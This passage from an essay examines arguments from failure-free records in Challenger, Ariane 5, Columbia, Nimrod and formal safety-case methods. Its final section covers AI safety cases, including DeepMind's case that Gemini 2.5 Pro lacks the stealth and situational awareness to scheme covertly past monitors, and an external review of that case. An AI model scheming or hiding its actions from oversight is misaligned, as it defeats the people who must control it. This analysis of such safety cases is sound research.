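On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. The forecast was below freezing. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission that they had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the Challenger launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice in flight reviews. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, testified that they had tried and failed to prove the motor would not work. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the commission criticised NASA for making a contractor show that the launch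 would be dangerous, rather than requiring someone to show that it would be safe. The commission wanted the burden of proof returned to those who wished to fly, and it asked for tests of the new joint over the full range of operating conditions, including temperature.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes part of this finding in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA had already accepted a formal case for flying with some erosion. Thiokol's engineers proposed a new temperature limit a few hours before launch, and in NASA's engineering culture anyone who proposed such a change was expected to support it with numbers. Vaughan argues that the managers applied their usual rules and did not invent a harsher one that night.

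She explains why decent people could demand what they did, but her account doesn't make the demand reasonable. The accepted safety case rested on flights at 53°F and above, so it no longer covered the launch once the forecast fell far below that, and NASA needed a new one. Thiokol's lack of numbers for colder conditions was a reason to wait, because nobody else had any either.

### What the undamaged flights showed

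The managers did discuss temperature that night. The worst leakage of gas past the seals had come on the coldest flight, at 53°F, but there had also been leakage at 75°F. The commission noted that the managers compared only flights with damaged O-rings. Engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights and found heat damage to the O-rings in the main joints on seven, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those seven temperatures show no obvious pattern on their own, but a pattern appears when the sixteen undamaged flights are included.

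| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70 to 75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76 to 81°F | 5 | 0 |

Every flight without damage had taken off at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after seeing the results.

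The sixteen undamaged flights, all in warm weather, are evidence that cold launches are dangerous. On one hypothesis, every flight has a 30% chance of damage, whatever the weather. On a second, cold flights are always damaged and warm ones are damaged 16% of the time. The sixteen undamaged warm flights are about twenty times as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first. Including the three damaged warm flights reduces the ratio to about three, and including the four damaged cold flights raises it to more than 300. (These chances are fitted to the same 23 flights, so the ratio is again too high.) A manager who counted the sixteen flights only as successes would have missed this evidence about launching in freezing weather.

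In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what NASA could have predicted from the 23 flights. They fitted a curve relating temperature to the chance of O-ring damage, then combined it with estimates of the chance that gas would blow past the damaged ring, erode the backup ring behind it and cause that ring to fail too. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the launch temperature they used. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut the chance to about 2%.

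The 13% figure depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Michael Lavine showed in 1991 that other curves can fit the flight data about as well and give very different estimates at 31°F. This makes the figure less reliable, but it doesn't help the case for launching, since the people who wanted to fly had no better evidence about such cold. Later writers said that the engineers should have drawn the right graph. Boisjoly and three colleagues replied in 2002 that the engineers had not had the temperatures for all the flights to hand that evening. The criticism therefore applies better to NASA's system for collecting and analysing flight data than to the engineers.

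### Ariane 5 and software presumed correct

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched by the European space programme on 4 June 1996, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Nobody was hurt. The engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 and saw little reason to change it because it had worked on dozens of flights.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the space the software allotted to it. The software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down the navigation unit. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a moment earlier. On Ariane 5, the failed calculation had no use after lift-off.

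The Ariane 5 inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the designers had considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault. The board recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and partly defines the standard of proof, though people can still disagree about which methods qualify.

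The board's rule might be stricter than necessary if the operating conditions had stayed the same, since Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software would guide an Ariane 4. But as with the Therac-25, engineers had moved software to a machine on which an old fault could do new harm. The fault could not appear on Ariane 4's flight path, so even a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed it. It was certain to appear on Ariane 5's path, and the board pointed out that one simulation with the guidance unit and the new path would have exposed it.

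### Foam strikes on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot air entered the wing through the damage as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the foam to the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of insulation near the point where the shuttle joined the tank.

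NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it had shed debris since Columbia's first flight in 1981, after which technicians replaced more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Over the life of the programme, shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, staff gradually stopped treating foam strikes as a threat to the vehicle and came to see them as a maintenance job between flights.

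During the launch of another shuttle in October 2002, foam from the left bipod ramp struck a booster. Specialists recommended classifying the strike as an anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers instead asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight was due to end. According to a slide at the review before the next launch, foam had not caused damage that threatened the flight in any of 112 flights, "including 3 known flights with bipod ramp foam loss".

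The number of past flights that count as evidence depends on which risk is being estimated. For the chance that foam destroys a shuttle on an ordinary flight, 112 survivals give a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 37, which is not reassuring. For the chance of disaster once a large piece has come off, only flights with similar losses count, and three survivals out of three give an upper limit of 63%. The board later found two more cases in old photographs, which NASA had missed. These brought the known losses from that ramp before Columbia's last flight to six, including the one in October 2002. Six survivals would still have given an upper limit of 39%.

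Before a later shuttle flight, NASA's safety office calculated a 99% chance that the bipod ramp area of the external tank would not shed foam again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this a sleight of hand, because the calculation miscounted the losses and included the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. The left ramp had lost foam on about 10% of the flights with pictures clear enough to show it. The briefing slides also wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. The board concluded that managers had no engineering analysis and had "used past success as a justification for future flights".

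### The demand for proof, and the test

During Columbia's flight, engineers who had seen film of the strike wanted the military to photograph the wing. Managers would not pursue the request unless the engineers could show that the pictures were essential. The board found that the engineers therefore had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had 17 years before. They needed the pictures to make their case. The board thought it would have made a great difference if any manager had asked for proof that the shuttle was unharmed.

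Boeing engineers analysed the foam strike while the shuttle was in orbit and admitted it was well outside their test data. They nevertheless assumed that soft foam would damage no more than the coating on the hard panels along the wing's front edge. James Oberg, a former mission-control engineer writing for Today, reported that investigators could find no record of NASA ever testing foam against those panels, though technicians had fired small pellets at them to imitate tiny meteorites.

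In July 2003 the board's investigators had a piece of foam fired from a gas gun at a real wing panel, at roughly the speed and angle of the strike. It made a hole about 40 centimetres across. In an earlier trial on fibreglass panels, parts of the wing edge had shifted in ways nobody had predicted. The tests could not reproduce every detail of the strike, but they disproved the assumption that foam was too soft to break a panel, which NASA could have tested in the same way at any time in the previous twenty years.

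### Nimrod and thirty years of flying

A Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the Nimrod aircraft, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that its safety case, written in 2004 and 2005, was fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or reduced when the parties signed the document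 off. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm.

Thirty years of Nimrod flights were better evidence than Chalmers had for his lifeboats, because fuel and hot pipes were in the aircraft on every flight. But the air force was using an ageing fleet more heavily, and maintenance was becoming harder. Most of the thirty years came from younger aircraft, so the record was weaker evidence than it seemed of how pipes and seals would behave in old ones. The safety cases Haddon-Cave criticised had a similar flaw, because they described the aircraft as designed and ignored their age. Few personnel at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed. On the Glória funicular too, people with direct knowledge of the machinery had little influence on the formal judgement of its safety.

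Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The writer would start from the hazards and have to show that each was under control. A new name alone cannot ensure this, but he also wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to play a major part in writing the case.

### How a warning becomes normal

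In her history of the O-rings, Vaughan describes how such arguments persuade people who know the system well, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Engineers see something the design did not predict, acknowledge that it may be dangerous, study it, find a reason to think the risk acceptable, and record that decision. The shuttle then flies safely, which appears to confirm their judgement. They compare the next anomaly, perhaps slightly worse, with the one they have already accepted rather than with the original design. No one has to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives.

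The foam decisions fit this description closely. In 1992, after a foam strike caused the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history, one NASA office recorded an "accepted flight risk" and another decided that there was no safety issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, a decade later, managers seemed conditioned not to regard foam as a flight safety concern. The Board's report uses Vaughan's term, normalisation of deviance, and Haddon-Cave uses it to describe the Nimrod's leaks.

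Proper engineering can look much like arguing from past success. Engineers often find that a limit was too strict and relax it after study, and they are often right. The difference is the reason for relaxing it. If engineers have found the cause of an anomaly and can predict how large it will be next time, later flights can test their explanation. NASA could do neither for the O-ring erosion or the foam, so each safe return showed only that the damage had not been too great on that flight.

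Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested a simpler version of this idea in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants controlling an imaginary Mars rover chose whether to drive on through a probable dust storm or stop and wait. Everyone received the same odds that the storm would wreck the rover. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on. The danger felt smaller to them, though they did not think the stated odds had changed.

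The participants had been told the odds, so the earlier escapes should have made no difference. If each storm has a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, the rover has a 22% chance of surviving three in a row, and the fourth storm will be just as dangerous as the first. Real managers rarely know the odds, so for them a safe outcome is some evidence that the risk is low. The experiment shows that near misses can sway people even when those near misses contain no information about the risk, but it does not show how much they should sway a manager who does not know the odds.

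The same researchers and their colleagues have repeated the general finding in other settings. In studies of hurricanes and floods published in 2011 and 2012, people who had escaped harm before were less willing to protect themselves, unless the description stressed how close the harm had come to happening. In 2016 Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley reported that American airlines had learned from near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not from those that looked more harmless. The research teams overlap, so these studies are extensions rather than independent replications. They do suggest a practical remedy, which is to record how close an event came to causing harm as well as the fact that it caused none.

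### What the inquiries could not see

Accident inquiries are limited because they look only at systems that failed, just as the NASA managers in the O-ring analysis looked only at flights with damage. Suppose 1,000 projects all have clean records, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, and 80% of the managers in each group defend their projects by citing the record. Investigators who study only the disasters will find this argument in four out of five of them. But it is just as common among the safe projects, so it doesn't help distinguish dangerous projects from safe ones.

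In his article, Oberg blames the loss of Challenger and four Mars probes, and the Hubble telescope's faulty mirror, on the belief that a system is safe in the absence of contrary evidence. But a fair test would also include the missions on which people believed the same thing and nothing went wrong.

The Columbia board noticed a selection effect of this kind in its own evidence. Five of the seven known losses of bipod foam had happened on Columbia's flights, and the investigators concluded that this was probably because Columbia had carried cameras on more of its flights than most other shuttles. On their figures, the cameras explain only part of the pattern. If every flight had the same chance of losing foam, the probability of finding at least five of the seven losses on Columbia would be about 1% without allowing for the cameras and about 5% after allowing for them.

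The other problem is hindsight, which tends to make earlier warnings look clearer to an inquiry than they were. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who decided before any flood, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Others learned that a flood had since happened, and 57% of them judged that the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. Both groups had the same information about the risk, and the second was told to ignore the outcome. Mersey tried to correct for hindsight when he refused to blame Captain Smith, but not when he said that the event had proved the practice bad.

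Selection and hindsight cast doubt on several conclusions that inquiries tend to draw. Five disasters cannot show how often an argument from past success leads to harm. Nor can they show that a certain culture causes accidents, unless someone looks for the same culture in organisations that have had none. They are also poor evidence of how likely each accident was beforehand. The Columbia board had more evidence than most inquiries because it could compare its accident with more than a hundred safe flights.

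Other findings do not depend on the outcome. The slide about foam was wrong about the ramp's design on the day it was shown. Forty per cent of the Nimrod's risks would have been badly handled even if the aircraft had landed safely. The O-ring data went no lower than 53°F before Challenger launched. Nobody had run the Ariane 5 guidance units on the new flight path, and the absence of sinkings in the trade had not tested any liner's lifeboats. A careful reviewer could have found each of these faults beforehand by asking what the record covered, and a committee did so for the lifeboats in 1886. The objection also does not apply to the physical tests, because the investigators' beliefs do not affect whether foam breaks a panel.

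The inquiries are less useful for deciding how much caution is justified, since none of them had to count the safe launches and voyages that a stricter rule would have stopped. In the two shuttle cases, the immediate drawbacks of caution look small. NASA could have waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger and asked for photographs of Columbia's wing while the crew kept working.

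## How safety cases handle evidence of no failure

Reviewers can ask what a failure-free record covers when they read the safety case, before any accident, provided its writers show how they got from the record to the claim. Claims-arguments-evidence, a notation that the consultancy Adelard developed in the 1990s, requires writers to write that step down.

### Ten thousand hours without a failure

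Suppose the railway wants to buy an electronic controller that slows the car as it nears a station. The maker offers this case:

Claim: the controller is acceptably safe.

Argument: a controller that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure will seldom fail.

Evidence: the maker's log shows 10,000 hours of use and no failures.

The inspector defines "acceptably" as at most one dangerous failure of the controller in a hundred years, or 500,000 hours, since the funicular runs 5,000 hours a year. By the rule of three, 10,000 hours without a failure support a limit of only one failure in about 3,300 hours. She then looks for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or an inference.

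| Defeater | What the inspector finds | What the record still supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures | One customer restarted the controller whenever it froze and kept no log, so she drops its 2,000 hours | At most 1 failure in 2,700 hours |
| Changed design | The maker has rewritten the software, and 3,000 of the remaining hours came before that | At most 1 in 1,700 hours |
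| Dependent observations | The other 5,000 hours come from pairs of controllers reading the same sensors, so she counts each pair once | At most 1 in 830 hours |
| Changed use | No customer runs the controller below freezing | The same, but only above freezing |
| Too little exposure | At 5,000 hours a year, 1 in 830 hours allows six failures a year | Far short of one failure in a hundred years |

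If the maker shows that the rewrite changed only the wording on the display, the older hours count again. If it tests the controller in a cold chamber, the claim may no longer need the condition about freezing. But to support the inspector's target, it would need 1.5 million hours without a failure, or 300 years of running on this line.

The railway could instead set a lower reliability target for the controller and add a separate device that stops the car whenever it goes too fast. If the device fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, six controller failures a year would lead to a runaway car about once in 170 years. The railway would need separate evidence for this argument, including about 3,000 failure-free demands on the device and some reason to think that one fault won't disable both the device and the controller.

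A search for unreported failures may also find one. Suppose the controller's memory shows that it froze once during the 10,000 hours, which were otherwise sound. The limit on the failure rate is then about one failure in 2,100 hours, which is still lower than 5,000 hours without a failure can support. A maker who discards a long record because it contains a failure may be left with weaker evidence.

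### Proven in use

The standard IEC 61508 has a formal version of the maker's argument. Developers normally must follow the standard from the start of a design. For an existing component, they may instead show that it is "proven in use", meaning operating experience makes dangerous design faults sufficiently unlikely. The experience must come from one specific configuration of the component. The earlier conditions of use must match the new ones or be sufficiently close, and the developer must analyse and test any differences. The developer also needs records of use and dangerous failures, and an effective system for reporting failures.

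The number of hours depends on which of four grades of reliability the component has to meet. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest grade allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 failure-free hours, and each higher grade takes ten times as many as the one below it. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 hours, ten times the rate the lowest grade allows, still has a 37% chance of running for 10,000 hours without a failure.

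Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the standard's guidance on these statistics "sparse and sometimes misleading". *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, calls the proven-in-use requirements for software weak because "adequate documentation" that faults are unlikely is, in effect, enough to meet them. Ladkin (2013) reports in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that the German national committee considered the criteria inappropriate and that many of the engineers who maintain the standard were dissatisfied with them.

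*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an example of how hard the "sufficiently close" requirement can be to satisfy. A temperature sensor works in harsh conditions every day, but its safety function is to keep working in even harsher ones when something else goes wrong. It may accumulate millions of hours of everyday use with almost none in those harsher conditions.

Failure reporting is another weak point. Suppose a maker has sold 1,000 sensors, assumes that each has run for a year, and has had none returned. That is 8.76 million hours, which supports a limit of one failure in 2.9 million hours, enough for the second grade. But if customers throw away four out of five failed sensors, the limit is only one in about 580,000 hours, enough for the lowest grade. In general, if customers report a fraction q of failures, T hours without a report give a 95% upper limit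 on the failure rate of

3/(qT)

The maker can't learn q from the returns, and would have to visit a sample of customers to estimate it.

Because software's inputs vary, an unchanging fault can cause failures at a measurable rate. Some engineers still reject such statistics for software altogether, because software doesn't wear out. Littlewood and Ladkin (2015) call statistical evaluation increasingly important and complain of a lack of practical guidance on how to do it.

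### Eliminative argument

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute turned the search for defeaters into a method called eliminative argumentation, which bases confidence on ruling out reasons for doubt. Someone might expect a light to come on because it came on the last hundred times. With this method, she would instead list the reasons it could fail, such as a dead bulb, a power cut or a loose wire, and rule them out one at a time.

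A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety argument, and it can attack the argument's claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For a controller that stops a car at a platform, "it once let the car overshoot the platform" attacks the claim, "the log may leave out restarts" attacks the evidence, and "what works in summer may not work in January" attacks the inference.

On this approach, a failure-free record is useful if it rules out a particular defeater. Ten thousand hours of ordinary running without a failure all but rule out the possibility that the controller fails about once every hundred such hours, but they leave open whether it fails in frost.

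Goodenough and his colleagues proposed scoring a case by the number of defeaters its writers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a score of 2|3 means "two out of three" and is not a probability, and that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that frost stops the controller, and a 1% chance for each of two other faults. Ruling out any two of these scores 2|3, but the remaining doubt is 20% if frost is the one left and 1% if it isn't. The list of defeaters is more useful than the score because the inspector can see from it which doubts remain, though it contains only those that somebody has thought of.

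### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2020) want each step in an argument to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. "No failure in 10,000 hours, therefore it seldom fails" is not deductive. To make it so, the writer has to add side conditions, for example that the log is complete and that the new railway will use the controller in the same way, and then provide evidence for each one.

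In one worked example, an analyst begins with a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will do that eventually, since even one that fails half the time would pass 1,000 tests in about 2,000 attempts. The analyst therefore changes the wording to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". She separates this fact from the inference that the system is reliable, and adds a side condition that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. A reviewer then asks whether the testers judged the results correctly, followed a sound procedure and tested the actual software, and these doubts become further claims to support.

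This may only move the doubt, since the analyst still can't prove that she has listed every way a test can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some steps will never be fully deductive. For those steps, they would add "other doubts" to the diagram as a claim with no evidence under it. This shows readers which part of the argument is unsupported, though it doesn't make the system safer.

They also want writers to measure whether evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim devised, is

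[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. It runs from −1 to 1. If a safe brake always passes, a pass in the test that catches 90% of unsafe brakes scores 0.82, and a pass in the test that catches 5% scores 0.03. Thirty years without a demand score zero. Since engineers rarely know these probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers.

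Small doubts add up in a large case. If the top claim depends on twenty independent claims, each 98% certain, the probability that all twenty are true is only 67%. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, all of which could produce implausible results. They therefore check that an argument is sound before assigning it a probability.

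*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the decision, but it does not require certainty. For example, if engineers design a system to survive two faults, a third might still occur. The evaluators have to estimate how likely and how harmful a third fault would be, then record a deliberate decision on whether to accept the risk.

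The standard also divides the burden of proof between the critic, who has to produce a credible doubt, and the writer, who then has to answer it. People can still disagree about what is credible. The funicular manager might say that nobody has seen rust on the brake, while the inspector says that brakes rust. The inspector's doubt should count if similar brakes have rusted and nobody has checked this one. Otherwise, the manager could keep any doubt from being credible by not checking.

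Few people seem to use Assurance 2.0 yet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that in a study of 19 practitioners, at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. The paper applies the method anyway because it should be useful for comparing cases even if the probabilities are unreliable. *Understanding* (2026) suggests that Assurance 2.0 should mark more clearly the assumptions that engineers know to be false but find useful. The constant failure rate behind the controller's figures may be one such assumption.

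### Fallacies in real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examines how often real safety cases contain faulty reasoning. The researchers found eight public cases and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. These covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing European airspace as a whole. Two of the researchers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their objections identified real fallacies.

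They counted 29 fallacies in the first case, 2 in the second and 14 in the third. The most common was using irrelevant evidence to support a claim. For example, the first case cited documents specifying the contents of pilots' training as evidence that the training was well designed.

None of the 45 was an argument from ignorance. One reviewer had marked a passage in the Swiss case as an argument from ignorance, but both reviewers later agreed that its reasoning was sound. (The paper's table lists one instance, followed by a footnote mark "2" that makes the count look like 12.) Greenwell and colleagues still included the fallacy in their final list of 33. Like Copi, they make an exception for a writer who cites a sufficiently exhaustive search.

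Finding no appeal to a failure-free record in three safety cases doesn't show that such appeals are rare. Even if the three were a random sample, none out of three would be compatible with a true share of up to 63%. All three also concerned proposals not yet in operation, so their writers had little reason to appeal to such a record.

The reviewers often noticed different things. In the airspace case, one found ten fallacies and the other eight, but only four were found by both. If every fallacy was equally easy to spot and the two worked independently, there were probably about 20 in all (10 × 8 ÷ 4), including six that neither noticed. A review that finds nothing wrong is therefore another record of no observed failure, and its value as evidence depends on how many of the mistakes the reviewer would normally catch.

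### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, thinks the trouble begins when engineers set out to argue that a system is safe. She defines a safety case as such an argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says one can always argue that something is safe, whether or not it is. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they are trying to show, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour (confirmation bias). An engineer who wants to show that the controller is safe will readily find the 10,000 hours, but may not think to ask about restarts.

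Suppose skilled writers can produce a persuasive safety case for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so a regulator who receives a persuasive case learns very little about whether the system is safe.

Leveson wants analysts to look for ways the system could cause harm. In her method, STPA, they start from the limits the system must stay within to be safe and work out how its controls could let it cross them. She reports that analysts used STPA on an American missile-defence system and found so many ways a missile could be launched by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. This is a further defeater for the controller's record, because a controller specified to brake too late on a wet rail can follow its specification for 10,000 hours without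 logging a failure.

The missile example is good evidence that people find dangers when they look for them. But Leveson compares this approach with fault trees, an older method of analysing how failures combine, so the example doesn't show that a well-run safety case would have missed those dangers.

### Counter-cases and independent review

Some defenders of safety cases answer that Leveson leaves out the regulator. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, points out that the operator chooses the arguments but the regulator scrutinises them. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* draws on first-hand experience of companies presenting the same case for the same equipment to regulators that require safety cases and to civil aviation authorities, and reports no systematic bias. This suggests that safety cases may be no worse than other forms of approval, but the same bias could affect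 both. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

Other defenders accept the objection and change the procedure. In a discussion with Bishop in *Safety Cases*, Andrew Rae suggested asking which tests would reveal it if the system lacked the property its makers claim. Bishop replied that Britain's nuclear regulator already requires checks, independent of the supplier, that could in principle refute the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a counter-case, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team's task is easier because it needs only one strong defeater. As of 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby did not yet know how well this works in practice.

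Suppose a team trying to break a safety case would find a fatal flaw in 70% of unsafe systems and never reject a safe one. Surviving the team's attack would then raise a persuasive case's likelihood ratio from 1.2 to about 4. A regulator should therefore ask who tried to break the case, how long they had and what they found.

*The Next Accident Awaits*, a summary of the debate by one of its participants, shows that the two sides agree on a lot. Both think that a safety case can't replace competent review. The summary's writer thinks every approach to safety needs strong review, but takes Leveson to believe that detailed rules reduce the effort this takes. That is plausible for lifts or boilers, where engineers have had generations to learn which rules work, but much less so for a new kind of machine. Leveson cites the Nimrod inquiry against safety cases, but Haddon-Cave, who led it, wanted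 to reform them rather than abolish them.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson also says there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective, and leading researchers in the field largely agree. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on whether the money and effort would do more good elsewhere. The main study, published by NASA in 2017, relied on interviews and earlier literature. Reports of large projects that had used safety cases were little more than detailed anecdotes.

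Serious accidents are too rare to show easily whether safety cases reduce them. Suppose one offshore platform in a hundred has a serious accident each year, and safety cases would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,900 platform-years without safety cases and the same number with them. Comparing the years before and after Piper Alpha wouldn't isolate the effect of safety cases, because they were only one of many changes that followed Lord Cullen's inquiry.

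The lack of evidence that safety cases work is a weak reason to think they don't, since nobody has run a study that would probably have detected a benefit. Habli and colleagues make a similar point, and add that most other safety activities are just as unproven. But this doesn't help someone deciding whether to spend money on a safety case or on something else.

Habli and colleagues proposed studies that compare safety cases with alternatives and measure results along the way, such as whether engineers come to understand better how software could cause harm. They expected the benefit to vary with the system. A more rigorous argument might add little for an aircraft's wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but might reduce incidents with software that taxis a pilotless aircraft. Such studies would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues weren't sure industry would pay for them. Later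 research has mostly concerned how to write and assess safety cases, and no controlled comparison of accident rates seems to have appeared.

In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues had planned an experiment that would require dozens of reviewers rather than dozens of accidents. They would insert fallacies at random into safety arguments, give the arguments to students and engineers, and see whether those who had the list of 33 fallacies found more of the inserted fallacies.

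## What an AI model's clean test results show

AI developers have begun to write safety cases before there is proof that such cases reduce accidents. Some of these cases rely on tests that ask a model to do something dangerous, such as hiding its actions from a monitor. Unlike in a test of the funicular brake, failure is the good result, because it suggests that the model can't do the dangerous thing.

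An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Buhl and colleagues with identifying it as a type of argument specific to advanced AI. The paper also explains that AI developers depend heavily on tests because they train a model on huge amounts of data and find out afterwards what it can do, whereas a brake's designer can calculate its strength from the drawings.

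The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause the harm, a model needs capability X.
2. If this model had X, the tests would probably have revealed it.
3. The tests did not reveal it.
4. So the model probably cannot cause the harm.

Premises 2 and 3 are another instance of Walton's argument from ignorance. Premise 1 connects the capability to the harm. No test of the model can check this premise, because it depends on what else could go wrong where people use the model.

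### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a case that the model lacks the capabilities to cause severe damage through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They argued that a scheming model would need two capabilities to cause such damage. One was stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, since ordinary oversight of employees stops everyone else. The other was basic situational awareness, the ability to use information about what it is and where it is running to get things done.

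*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the model solved two of DeepMind's five stealth tests and two of its eleven situational awareness tests. The model had not reached the company's critical level for any danger, and Google concluded that it was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". Because the model solved some of the tests, premise 3 depends on how many successes DeepMind was willing to allow.

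If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to scheme, showing that it lacks either one is enough to show that it can't scheme. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If those judgements are independent, she can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. But both judgements assume that the tests bring out what the model can do. If that assumption is wrong, both judgements may be wrong, and in the worst case the second set of tests adds nothing to the 80%. Bishop and Bloomfield's advice to build a case from two chains of argument only works if the chains share no assumptions.

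### What the reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines the case using Assurance 2.0. Robin Bloomfield, who co-authored that method, took part. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has the right goals. They also considered the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and found DeepMind unusually open about the case's possible defeaters.

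They then challenged premise 1 with two software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad software release. Ordinary checks failed in both cases, so causing the damage did not require stealth.

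These examples are not equally strong. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, and they set the financial threshold at $1 billion, which Knight Capital's loss did not reach. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind's reasoning concerned scheming. But DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming, and the CrowdStrike failure counts against a claim that broad. The failure also undermines DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot do severe damage.

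The reviewers made a similar point about situational awareness. A model that can't work out where it is running may not need to if an employee puts that information in its instructions or gives it an account with too many permissions.

Their verdicts on the tests were as follows.

| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the capability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
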